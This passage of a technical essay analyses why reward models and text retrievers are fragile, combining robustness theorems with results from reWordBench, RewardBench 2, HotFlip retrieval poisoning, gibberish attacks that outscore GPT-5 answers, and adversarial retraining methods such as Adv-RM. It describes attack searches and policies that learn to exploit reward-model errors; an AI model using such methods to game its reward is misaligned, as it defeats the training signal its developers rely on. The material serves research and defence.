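The overall risk again depends on how the errors are spread across classes. Suppose every answer has 40 slots and the base error rate is 1 per cent. If the model misjudges 1 per cent of the versions in every class, 20 swaps raise the adversarial risk to at least 99 per cent. If it misjudges every version in 1 per cent of the classes and none elsewhere, the risk stays at 1 per cent even with all 40 swaps.

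Concentration matters only if the attacker has a reason to limit the number of swaps, for instance because a reader or a filter might notice too many. Otherwise, the attacker can turn any version into any other, so one misjudged version in a trillion makes the entire class vulnerable. A version that rare may be hard to find, but if 1 per cent of versions are misjudged, an attacker who tries them at random needs about 100 attempts on average.

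An answer would have to be fairly long to contain 40 slots with true synonyms. Chiang and Lee examined the 30 candidates that attacks typically consider for a word. The list based on embeddings contained on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, and the two lists based on a language model contained 0.08 and 0.14. At 0.22 per word, an answer would need at least 180 words to have 40 slots. A shorter answer might be enough, since WordNet may miss some acceptable swaps and whole phrases can vary too. Treating the slots as independent is also an idealization, because a reader who sees "car" in one sentence and "automobile" in the next may wonder whether there are two vehicles.

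### How reward models respond to rewording

The effect of rewording therefore depends on how a model's errors are spread within each meaning class. If every class contained either only errors or no errors, rewording would never change which of two responses the model prefers.

Wu and colleagues tested this with reWordBench, which alters the examples in RewardBench. RewardBench is a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They applied 28 transformations to the inputs of ten reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven of the models output a score for each response, and three are language models that read both responses and pick one. Some transformations use fixed templates, some imitate natural noise such as typos, and some target code, mathematics or safety. None uses information about the model being tested.

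Few transformations leave quality exactly the same. Putting quotation marks around an answer, for example, might justify a slightly lower score. Wu and colleagues therefore mostly altered both responses in the same way and checked whether the model still preferred the better one. The table shows accuracy before and after seven of the transformations for two models developed by Skywork, one with 8 billion parameters that outputs scores and one with 70 billion that picks a response.

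| Transformation | 8B scoring model | 70B choosing model |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 93% → 92% |
| One random word deleted | 91% → 89% | 92% → 90% |
| A wrong letter in 30% of words | 91% → 85% | 92% → 89% |
| Prompt and responses paraphrased | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by identical-looking characters | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats of right and wrong maths solutions swapped | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
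| The other response's code added after the end of each program | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

These models lost only 2 points when a word was deleted, which can change the meaning, but 16 and 10 points when the text was paraphrased, which is supposed to preserve it. In the last row, the added code never runs, so the better program still works and the worse one still doesn't, but the 8B model ranked most of these pairs the wrong way round. The mathematics row has a simpler explanation. In RewardBench, correct solutions always put the final answer in a box and incorrect ones put it under a heading, and the models had apparently learned to rely on this difference.

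The paraphrase results give a lower bound on the share of classes that contain an error, where a class is a prompt with its two responses, together with all faithful rewordings of them. The 8B model misranked 9 per cent of the original pairs and 25 per cent of the paraphrased ones, so at least 25 per cent of the classes contain an error, and at least 16 per cent contain both a correct ranking and a wrong one. These figures come from only two versions per class. Testing more versions could raise them but not lower them, and a search guided by the model's scores would probably raise them further.

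The bound assumes that the paraphrases are faithful. Unfaithful paraphrases could explain the entire drop only if rewording changed which response was better, or erased the difference, in at least one pair in six. The manual checks by Wu and colleagues make this unlikely, but they were small. The starting accuracy may also be inflated, since developers compete on RewardBench and their models may be fitted to its wording. In that case the original version is not typical of its class, though the rankings still depend on the wording.

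If two versions of a response to the same prompt deserve equal scores but receive scores that differ by g, the model must be off by at least g/2 on one of them, even if nobody knows the correct score. Wu and colleagues found that some transformations changed the scores drastically but hardly affected the rankings. Some of the change in scores may be harmless, because the transformations often altered the prompt as well, and only differences between scores for the same prompt matter.

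More recent work measures stability over more than two versions. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) takes the variance of an AI judge's scores across rewordings of one response and divides it by the variance when the judge scores an identical text repeatedly. A ratio above 1 means that the scores vary more across rewordings than across repeated scorings of the same text. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) applies the idea to reward models that use a robot's movements to score its progress towards a goal described in words. It keeps the movements fixed and replaces the description with verified paraphrases. Neither kind of measurement can detect a class that the model misjudges in the same way every time.

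Developers can also train for stability. Wu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss equal to ten times the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. With the penalty, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 1.4 points instead of 5.0 on ordinary chat prompts, and by 3.9 instead of 11.8 on safety prompts. The drop was almost unchanged on difficult chat prompts and grew slightly on reasoning prompts. Most of the improvement on ordinary chat came from lower accuracy on the original wording, which fell from 93.6 to 90.5 per cent, while accuracy on paraphrases rose by only about half a point. The meaning-class bound would lead us to expect this, because forcing a class to share one score groups errors together without necessarily removing them. Averaged over all the transformations, however, accuracy on altered chat examples rose from 78.3 to 82.6 per cent. Tamber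 and colleagues found that a similar penalty gave limited protection against their attacks.

How a model computes its score can matter even more. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual design, which has an output layer for the score, with *implicit* reward models, which have no such layer. An implicit model's score is a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability.

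Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and marked the agreeing ones as better for training. Both the usual design and the implicit models learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases that used different words, the usual design still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 per cent correctly, far worse than guessing. The implicit models therefore had a base error rate of zero on the training wording, even though nearly every class contained an error.

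Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to what a training step changes. In a model with a separate output layer, if the rest of the network is held fixed, a step raises the score of any response whose internal representation resembles the preferred response's more than the rejected one's. Paraphrases usually have similar representations, so their scores rise too. In an implicit model, the effect of a step also depends on the exact tokens. Making one word more probable can make a synonym that fits the same place less probable, which lowers the score of a response with the same meaning. The usual design, with a separate output layer, was also more robust on general chat data that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French and Spanish, though it too lost accuracy there.

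## Token embeddings, where text has a norm

A language model computes with vectors, so paraphrases can have similar internal representations. Its first layer replaces each token with a fixed vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding, and the later layers transform these vectors. Vectors have lengths and distances between them, so an attacker who can alter them can make changes as slight as the faint noise in the ox photograph. Working with embeddings is therefore the most direct way to try to apply the image theorems to text.

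Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and represents each one as an embedding of 4,096 numbers. A 500-token response is therefore a point with 2,048,000 coordinates.

### Most points are not texts

Only about 10²²⁵³ of these points are texts. A finite set has no volume, so the peak density U_c is infinite, but the cube theorem requires it to be bounded. Adding noise, as Shafahi and colleagues suggest for images, doesn't help. If coordinates run from 0 to 1 and the noise moves each by at most 0.1, the blurred texts fill less than one part in ten to the power of 1.4 million of the cube. The theorem then gives no guarantee unless the budget exceeds the typical distance between two random points.

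Nearly all the vectors close to a text's embedding correspond to no text. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) notes that most points in the embedding space likewise correspond to no single token. Suppose that all token embeddings have the same norm and are roughly at right angles to one another. Swapping one token in a 500-token response then moves the response's embedding by about 6 per cent of its norm. Any smaller change produces vectors that match no text, and if the change is less than half as large, rounding each vector to the nearest token's embedding recovers the original text. Real embeddings are less evenly spaced, but there are still gaps between them.

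A policy outputs tokens, so neither best-of-n nor RLHF can exploit an error at a point in embedding space that matches no text. Only someone who can feed vectors directly into the reward model can reach such an error. That is usually the developer, who may do so deliberately during training as a defence (covered in the next section). It is also unclear what would count as an error at these points, because a point halfway between the embeddings of "safe" and "unsafe" has no meaning and so no correct score. The prediction-change definition still applies to such points, but the error-region definition does not.

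Embeddings do help attackers find real texts. The HotFlip attack calculates how the model's output would respond to a small movement of each embedding, and uses these slopes to estimate which token swaps would change the output most. It then makes those swaps, so its result is always a sequence of tokens.

### The law of robustness

Some theorems constrain the model without assuming a base error rate. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure a model's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the distance the input moves. Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples in d dimensions, and the labels contain random noise with variance σ². If the model's mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε, it has fitted some of the noise. In that case, apart from constant and logarithmic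 factors,

L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about n · d. The law requires the inputs to satisfy a form of isoperimetry. For every function f with Lipschitz constant L, and every t,

P(f(x) differs from its mean by t or more) ≤ 2 · exp(−dt² / (2cL²))

where c is a constant that doesn't grow with d. Gaussian noise, spheres and cubes meet this condition when inputs are scaled to a length of about 1. The argument is simplest for a perfect fit to random labels of +1 and −1.

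1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, it cannot output both +1 and −1 often. At least one of the two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. Both labels are common among the n examples, so the probability that this function fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. The probability that any of them fits is at most exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L².

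Reward models meet the noise condition, because annotators often disagree. But Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer can avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training before the model fits those random disagreements. The law's use of squared error is a smaller obstacle, because Das and colleagues have extended the law to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026).

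Isoperimetry is much harder for text to satisfy, even if the tokens are independent. If the 500-token response is scaled to length 1 and the embeddings stay at right angles, two different tokens in the same position are 0.063 apart. Let f be 0 if the first token comes from one half of the vocabulary and 0.063 if it comes from the other, where each half has probability one half. Then f has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and is always 0.032 from its mean. With 2,048,000 dimensions, this is consistent with isoperimetry only if c is at least about 1,500, so the text's effective dimension in the law, d/c, is at most about 1,400.

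A collection that is half English and half French has an effective dimension of at most about 3 by the same calculation, because a function can separate the two languages by a wide margin. The law can still apply, since Bubeck and Sellke also allow mixtures of groups that each satisfy isoperimetry, provided there are far fewer groups than training examples. This condition rules out treating every text as its own group, which would satisfy isoperimetry trivially.

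Bubeck and Sellke had hoped that real data lie on smooth, positively curved surfaces, where isoperimetry holds. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether token embeddings look like a sample from any smooth surface. They counted how many tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a smooth surface with k dimensions, the count grows as r^k, so a log-log plot of the count against r is a straight line with slope k. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope was about 53. Around many other tokens, the slope changed abruptly, and all four models they examined, including Mistral 7B, failed the test. A distribution can fail this test and still satisfy isoperimetry, but the result removes one reason for expecting text to satisfy it.

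*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the isoperimetry condition and proves that L is at least about ε · √(n/p) for any distribution within a ball of radius 1, under any norm. The factor √d disappears because the corresponding inequality for arbitrary bounded data has no d in its exponent. The paper also proves a lower bound of about ε · n^(1/d) for models of any size, but n^(1/d) is only 1.01 with 100,000 examples and 1,400 dimensions.

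The table applies the two laws to a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 100,000 training examples. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors containing ε, nearly all of which would weaken the bounds further.

| Law | Dimension | Lower bound on L |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke, if texts filled the space | 2,048,000 | 5.1 |
| Bubeck and Sellke, independent tokens | at most 1,400 | at most 0.13 |
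| Wu, Huang and Zhang, any texts | not used | 0.004 |

A model with a Lipschitz constant of 1 is already smooth at this scale, so the last two rows don't rule out a smooth reward model. The law requires more parameters for large image datasets because they contain more examples. For ImageNet, with 14 million images, Bubeck and Sellke speculate that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. But having enough parameters doesn't make a model smooth, so a large reward model may still be fragile for other reasons.

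Even a high Lipschitz constant would be weak evidence about attacks with real text, because the steepest point may lie between the embeddings of real texts. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label, which depends less on one extreme point. The paper recommends its version for transformers because self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in general. This version still assumes isoperimetry, and with the figures in the second row, it only limits the average distance to several times the length of a response. Embeddings are bounded, so a reward model does have a finite Lipschitz constant on text, but general estimates of it are very loose. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) explains that the upper bound for a transformer is a product over its blocks.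 With 32 blocks and a factor of 1.5 for each, the bound would be about 430,000.

### Networks with random weights

Another group of theorems assumes nothing about the inputs but assumes that the network's weights are random. The simplest example is a linear function w · x with a random w in d dimensions. The output is typically about 1/√d of the product of the lengths of w and x, so moving x by about 1/√d of its length is enough to change the output's sign.

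*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that networks of fixed depth behave the same way. Such a network is almost linear near any given input, so with high probability a single step along the gradient flips the sign of the output. The step's relative size is at most a constant times 1/√d, although the constant grows exponentially with depth. The layers may have very different widths, as long as none is exponentially wider than another. Extremely deep random networks are an exception, because their output is nearly constant.

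*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) covers inputs that are sequences of vectors, like embedded text. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. In one version of the theorem, only the first layer has to be random and convolutional, and it can be followed by any number of layers of any width. All activation functions must be odd, meaning that flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output.

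The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations instead of one for the data. Applying one rotation to every embedding has the same effect as applying the opposite rotation to the first layer's weights. All orientations of the weights are equally likely, so applying a random network to one text is like applying a fixed network to a randomly rotated copy of it. Because the activations are odd, half of the rotated copies give a positive output and half a negative one. The inequality then implies that nearly every copy is close to another whose output has the opposite sign.

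With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the theorem gives a 99 per cent chance that a change of at most 20 per cent of the input's norm flips the sign. If the 500 embeddings point in unrelated directions, a change of about 1 per cent is enough. But the altered embeddings are slightly rotated and almost certainly don't correspond to any text. Daniely's proof also doesn't give a method for finding the change. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows that one gradient step finds a change of about 1/√d of the input's norm, if the depth is fixed and the width doesn't increase too much from layer to layer.

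Trained transformers do not meet the conditions of these theorems. Their weights are no longer random, their layers depend on one another, and the theorems do not cover attention layers. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. A reward model comes closest to meeting the conditions at the start of training, when its new output layer usually has random weights. A change of about 1/64 in the vector entering that layer would then typically flip the score's sign. But the sign of a Bradley-Terry score has no meaning, and training changes the weights.

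In *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) analyse only a single attention layer with random weights. They prove that replacing one token's embedding can change the layer's output by a fixed fraction, however long the text, because many positions shift nearly all their attention to the new vector. In an ordinary random layer, the largest relative change shrinks as 1/√n for a text of n tokens, to roughly 4 per cent at 500 tokens. Their result is compatible with the continuity theorem of Pasten and colleagues, in which one token matters less and less as a text grows, because that theorem fixes the transformer while the text grows, whereas Bombari and Mondelli require embeddings with more dimensions than the text has tokens. Their replacement can also be any vector of limited size, so there may be no real token with the same effect. They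 regard this sensitivity as desirable because one word can change a text's meaning.

### How evenly embeddings are spread

A simpler property of embeddings is isotropy, which is how evenly vectors are spread over directions. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) measured it in retrieval models, which turn each query and document into a single vector and return the documents that best match the query. For each model, the paper averaged the cosine of the angle between two document vectors over 100,000 random pairs. A high average means that the vectors lie in a narrow cone.

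Across seven models, crowding (the average cosine) was strongly correlated with fragility (the loss of retrieval quality). On MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries, the correlation was 0.91 for misspelled queries and 0.97 for queries with synonyms swapped in. On two other datasets, the correlations for these changes ranged from 0.71 to 0.92. For paraphrased queries, the correlation was significant on only one of the three datasets.

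Seven models are a small sample, and an experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that crowding isn't the cause. They trained a small model with a penalty on high cosines, which reduced its average cosine from 0.80 to 0.14 without harming retrieval, but the model wasn't consistently more robust across the five kinds of query change they tested. They also averaged the spectral norms of each model's weight matrices, a rough proxy for its Lipschitz constant, and found no significant correlation between that average and robustness.

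Isotropy also doesn't determine whether a distribution has concentration of measure. Suppose a distribution puts equal probability on every point that lies on an axis at distance 1 from the origin. It is isotropic, with an average cosine of zero and equal variance in every direction. But the points are at least 1.41 apart, so expanding any half of them by a distance of 1 adds none of the others.

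### Sentence embeddings as a measure of meaning

The distance between the embeddings of two whole texts looks like a good substitute for their difference in meaning. Euclidean distance and the angle between vectors are both symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, so they avoid the formal problems with human judgements of similarity. The popular "cosine distance", 1 minus the cosine of the angle, violates the triangle inequality. Rotating a vector by 30 degrees twice in the same direction gives two distances of 0.13, which add up to 0.27, but the distance from start to end is 0.50.

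The distance is a less reliable guide to meaning. The similarity filters in the previous section let "good" become "bad" because the embedding barely moved, while changes that should preserve meaning can move it too far. Li and colleagues found that replacing words in a query with synonyms consistently harmed retrieval in every family of models, and that paraphrasing did so on most datasets.

Meaningless text can also score as a close match. Li and colleagues used HotFlip to write 50 documents of 50 tokens each, mostly fragments of words in several languages, and added them to a collection of millions. With the model BGE-M3, at least one of these documents appeared in the top 20 results for 55 per cent of new queries on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. With another model, GTE, none appeared in the top 20 for any query. The attack succeeded on more than 99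 per cent of queries against an older model, Contriever, but that model scores by dot product, which increases with a vector's length as well as its closeness to the query.

For every pair of models, documents written to fool one fooled the other less than 1 per cent of the time. A filter that required two unrelated models to agree would have stopped nearly all of these documents, although an attacker who knew about the filter could search for text that fools both.

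Despite these failures, sentence embeddings would let researchers estimate concentration for text, at least under this distance. The half-space method that Prescott and colleagues used for images needs only a sample of vectors. Any text within the budget of a text in the half-space is also within the budget of the half-space, so counting the sampled texts within the budget of the half-space gives an upper limit on the expansion, as it does for images. But even a small expansion wouldn't rule out attacks that preserve the meaning while moving the embedding a long way.

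## Reward models under attack, and their base error rate

Theorems that rely on expanding an error region need a base error rate above zero. Reward models meet this condition on ordinary text, because even the best misrank some pairs of responses. The error rate depends on where the responses come from and who decides which response is better.

### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. On most prompts, a model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 per cent across six domains. Zhang and colleagues fooled this same model with gibberish. It still has the highest RewardBench 2 result among models that output a score in the comparison by *Skill-RM* (2026).

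The reward model's failure rate varied widely between domains. It failed on 1.6 per cent of prompts when the wrong responses were off topic or unresponsive, 3.3 per cent for safety, 15.4 per cent for factual accuracy, 22.4 per cent for mathematics and 33.7 per cent for precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

These rates are per prompt, but misranking concerns pairs. In the five domains with a single correct response, the model failed on an average of 15.3 per cent of prompts. In each failure, at least one of the three wrong responses outscored the correct one, so the model misranked between 5.1 and 15.3 per cent of the pairs.

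Error rates differ between benchmarks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes RM-Bench as a test of whether a model can detect subtle differences in content despite differences in length, formatting and style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that the same Skywork model has an error rate of 7.2 per cent on RM-Bench, and that a version trained on a larger set of 40 million preference pairs has an error rate of 4.0 per cent. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters ranked 88.9 per cent of the easy pairs correctly but only 42.1 per cent of the hard ones, where random guessing would average 50 per cent.

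Different kinds of model also make errors on different tasks. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) tested a language model that judges responses using a list of learned criteria. It scored 81.9 per cent on precise instructions, compared with 64.1 per cent for a Skywork model, but only 72.4 per cent on safety, where the Skywork model scored 96.7 per cent.

These differences hardly affect Talagrand's bound. For texts of 500 independent tokens, raising the base error rate from 1 to 15 per cent only lowers the attack budget that covers 99 per cent of texts from 68 token changes to 58.

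### When annotators disagree

The annotators whose preferences train reward models often disagree. OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT, an assistant model from 2022, agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons.

If annotators disagree at this rate and one randomly chosen annotator labels each pair in a dataset, even a reward model that always matched the majority preference would contradict between 16 and 27 per cent of the labels. The figure is 16 per cent if annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, and 27 per cent if they are unanimous on 46 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest.

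Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained reward models on two public datasets about harmful requests. On new pairs, the models agreed with only 63.3 and 68.8 per cent of the labels. Some of the mismatches must be model errors, and others are probably labels that a second annotator would have reversed, but we can't tell from accuracy alone how many there are of each.

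When people are evenly split over which of two responses is better, neither response is the worse one, so no ranking is an error. The general theorem works with any definition of an error, so a researcher could treat the majority's choice as correct, or count only pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. The benchmark by Malik and colleagues comes close to the second option. It uses programs to check whether responses follow precise instructions, and it labels a response as factually accurate or inaccurate only if two language models agree. Its error rates therefore describe fairly clear cases, and little can be inferred from them about contested ones.

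One domain of the benchmark covers ties, where a prompt has several equally correct answers. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model will almost always score one slightly higher, which is not a misranking. Malik and colleagues therefore check that every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and that the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the correct answers.

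Judges can also disagree about whether an attack has worked. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a method called Adv-RM to train a language model to write poor responses that a reward model would score highly. When the target was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, human judges counted 83 per cent of the attacks as successful, while two AI judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, counted 71 per cent and 24 per cent. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the same responses may also have fooled the AI judges. But for synonym swaps aimed at a Skywork model, DeepSeek-R1 counted more successes than people did, 56 per cent compared with about 20 per cent.

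### From benchmark pairs to a policy's outputs

A reward model's base error rate depends on the source of the texts it scores. The responses in RewardBench 2 come from people and from 20 language models, some of which were instructed to make subtle factual errors. A policy in training produces a different mixture of responses, which keeps changing as the policy learns which responses the reward model scores highly.

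In one version of their attack, Zhang and colleagues started with a language model whose output they had scrambled into gibberish. Before any training, 1.1 per cent of its responses outscored the reference answer to the same prompt. After training on the reward model's scores, 100 per cent did. The reward model itself did not change, and its failure rate on RewardBench 2 was about 16 per cent, so that failure rate predicted neither figure.

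Bukharin and colleagues found a less extreme difference between ordinary responses and those written by an attacking model, using two reward models they had trained on the same data with different random seeds. The size of the disagreement between the two reward models was almost unrelated to quality for ordinary responses (a correlation of −0.05), but for the attacking model's responses the correlation was −0.70, so those with large disagreement tended to be bad. A check calibrated on one kind of text may therefore work quite differently on the other.

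Malik and colleagues found another reason that benchmark rank is an imperfect guide to policy training: a policy can turn out much worse if its reward model was built from a different family of language models than the policy. They conclude that picking the reward model with the highest score doesn't guarantee a good policy.

### How many edits it takes to reach an error

The attacks by Tamber and colleagues come closest to measuring the distance from the error region. They attacked a reward model with 3 billion parameters, using 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one correct and three rejected responses. They edited every rejected response until it outscored the correct one, testing up to 256 candidate edits per step for at most 512 steps.

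The table shows the results before and after adversarial training. "Simple edits" are changes that resemble typos, such as swapped letters and duplicated words. HotFlip is the gradient-guided attack from the previous section, and the last attack in the table is the one from the slur-generator example.

| Attack | Success before | Average steps before | Success after | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
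| Simple edits | 93.3% | 98 | 62.7% | 276 |
| HotFlip token swaps | 95.3% | 94 | 64.7% | 272 |
| Blank-filling replacements | 99.3% | 49 | 97.0% | 83 |

The increase in steps is partly due to more failures, because Tamber and colleagues recorded each failed attack as 512 steps. If the averages include those failures, successful attacks with simple edits took about 68 steps before training and 136 after, compared with 73 and 141 for HotFlip and 45 and 70 for blank-filling.

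These numbers are rough measures of distance. A search can miss a shorter sequence of edits or edit the same place twice, so the nearest error may be closer than the number of steps suggests. Tamber and colleagues used only prompts on which every model they tested had ranked the responses correctly, so the rejected responses were probably farther from an error than usual.

The averages before training are similar to the 68 changes that Talagrand's bound gives for 500 independent tokens, but this doesn't confirm the theorem. The rejected responses are ordinary text, whose tokens aren't independent, and many of the edited responses are text that nobody would write.

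Adversarial training provides better evidence about the role of concentration. After training, simple edits and HotFlip needed far more steps to fool the model, while its average accuracy on RewardBench 2 and a set of human preferences fell only from 63.3 to 62.9 per cent. The errors moved farther away even though the measured error rate stayed about the same, whereas on the two spheres a defence had to reduce the number of errors. So the original model was more fragile than its error rate required.

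A comparison of three Skywork models gives similar evidence. The 3-billion-parameter version was generally harder to attack than the 8-billion one, even though it makes more errors on RewardBench 2, where it scores 74.7 on average and the larger model scores 84.1. The 1-billion-parameter version was also generally easier to attack than the 3-billion one, so robustness did not consistently rise or fall with size.

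The training combined four methods. Three trained on text altered by simple edits, HotFlip swaps or inserted sentences. The fourth moved every token's embedding a small distance in the direction that increased the training loss. Used alone, the fourth method lowered the success rate of attacks using simple edits only from 93.3 to 89.0 per cent, and that of attacks using blank-filling replacements from 99.3 to 98.0 per cent. Protection against these shifted embeddings, which match no text, carried over only weakly to attacks that use real text.

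Inserted sentences were a minor problem for this reward model even before the combined training, when adding an unrelated sentence to a correct response raised the response's score in 2.3 per cent of cases. After the training, the rate was 0.03 per cent.

Tamber and colleagues then used larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters, to train policies. An AI judge compared the policies on 1,774 prompts. With the weaker of two KL penalties, it preferred the policy trained with the more robust reward model on 46.3 per cent of prompts and the other policy on 42.6 per cent. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1 and 39.9 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The policies trained with the more robust models also stayed closer to the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence.

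The ordinary reward model was still useful. With the weaker penalty, the judge preferred the policy trained on this model for 55.5 per cent of prompts and the untrained policy for 39.2 per cent. An edit search on the smaller model almost always found an error, but a policy trained for one pass over the prompts under a KL penalty may not find such errors, or enough of them to outweigh its gains.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

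Zhang and colleagues' gibberish shows how reliably a search can find overrated text, but it doesn't measure distance because it doesn't start from an existing response. They attacked two Skywork reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. For each of 100 prompts, they sampled eight responses from each attack and compared each response's score with the score of a GPT-5 answer.

| | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
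|---|---|---|
| Average score of GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| First attack: share that outscored GPT-5 | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| Second attack: share that outscored GPT-5 | 100% | 92.9% |
| Random tokens: share that outscored GPT-5 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The attacks produce responses made of repeated code fragments, stray punctuation and words from several languages. In one example, the task was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The Llama-based model gave GPT-5's story a score of +30.63 and a string full of programming terms +43.75. A human reader would easily choose the story, so disagreement between readers can't explain these errors.

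Some of the high scores depended on nearly the whole response. Zhang and colleagues cut off the responses from the first attack on the Llama-based model at various points. The responses scored about +7 on average at 1,792 tokens, well below the scores of GPT-5's answers, but above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

### Talagrand's bound for random tokens

The random strings in the last row of the table meet the theorem's conditions almost exactly. Each consists of 2,048 tokens drawn independently and uniformly, so they follow a product distribution. The Qwen-based model's measured error rate on these strings is 1%, because it scored eight of the 800 above GPT-5's answer even though all of them were worthless as answers.

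Suppose that for some prompt, 1 per cent of random strings win in this way. By Talagrand's bound, at least 99 per cent of random strings then lie within b changes of a winning one, as soon as

exp(−b²/2048) / 0.01 ≤ 0.01

which holds from b = 138. That is less than 7 per cent of the string, whereas two random strings differ in practically every position. Half of all strings lie within 105 changes.

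Eight wins are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the bound does not depend much on it. The budget is 145 changes at a rate of 0.4 per cent and 133 at 2 per cent.

A more serious problem is that the 1 per cent is an average over 100 prompts, while the bound applies to each prompt separately. The attacker can change only the tokens of the response, because changing the prompt would also change the reference answer. If all eight wins came from a single prompt, we could conclude nothing about the other 99.

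The wins were probably concentrated on a few prompts. For a given prompt, the eight random strings typically scored close together, with an average minimum of −9.05 and an average maximum of −6.87. The average reference answer scored about 15 points above that maximum. A random string could hardly win on a prompt with such a large gap, so most of the wins probably came from prompts where GPT-5's answer scored unusually low. Continuity and concentration together would also predict this narrow spread for long random sequences.

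For the other prompts, the bound could still be useful if the rate were tiny but not practically zero. If one in a billion random strings won, 99 per cent of strings would lie within 228 changes of a winning string. But no sample of ordinary size can establish such a rate.

Zhang and colleagues decoded the random tokens into text, which the reward model split into tokens again, not necessarily the same ones. The theorem still applies, because the steps from the random tokens to the final score together form a single function. But the 138 changes are to the random tokens, and they may alter a different number of the tokens the reward model reads.

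For the Llama-based model, none of the 800 random strings won. The average rate is therefore unlikely to be above about 0.4 per cent, but this result gives no lower limit. The attacks did find winning strings, so the rate for those prompts isn't exactly zero. However, a single winning string is far too little to make the bound useful. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a particular string of 2,048 tokens has a probability of around 1 in 10 to the power of 10,460. Talagrand's bound then gives a budget of about 7,000 changes, when 2,048 are enough to produce any string at all.

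Even where the bound of 138 holds, it applies to turning one piece of gibberish into another, and a policy doesn't write uniformly random tokens. The scrambled text that won 1.1 per cent of the time before training had a similar error rate, but the bound doesn't cover it because its tokens came from a language model and were not independent.

### Retraining on the errors

If a search can find a reward model's errors, a developer can add them to the training data as rejected responses. Retraining may then remove the errors, or the new model may make different ones. Two methods from 2025 offer partial evidence about which happens.

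Adv-RM, a method by Bukharin and colleagues, trains a language model to attack a reward model. It rewards the attacker for responses that the target scores above average for the prompt but a second reward model scores very low. Human judges counted 79 to 100 per cent of its attacks on three leading reward models as successful. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

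To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response preferred over an attack, and trained a new model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional one. The reward models' accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

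The longer policy training is good evidence that the repair removed errors that matter in practice. The failure of the attack is weaker evidence, because Adv-RM can find an error only if the second reward model doesn't share it. A different search might succeed. Bukharin and colleagues had little success with synonym swaps, testing about 100 variants of each response. Tamber and colleagues tested up to about 131,000 candidate edits and nearly always succeeded with blank-filling replacements. They warn that a small search budget can make a model look robust when it isn't.

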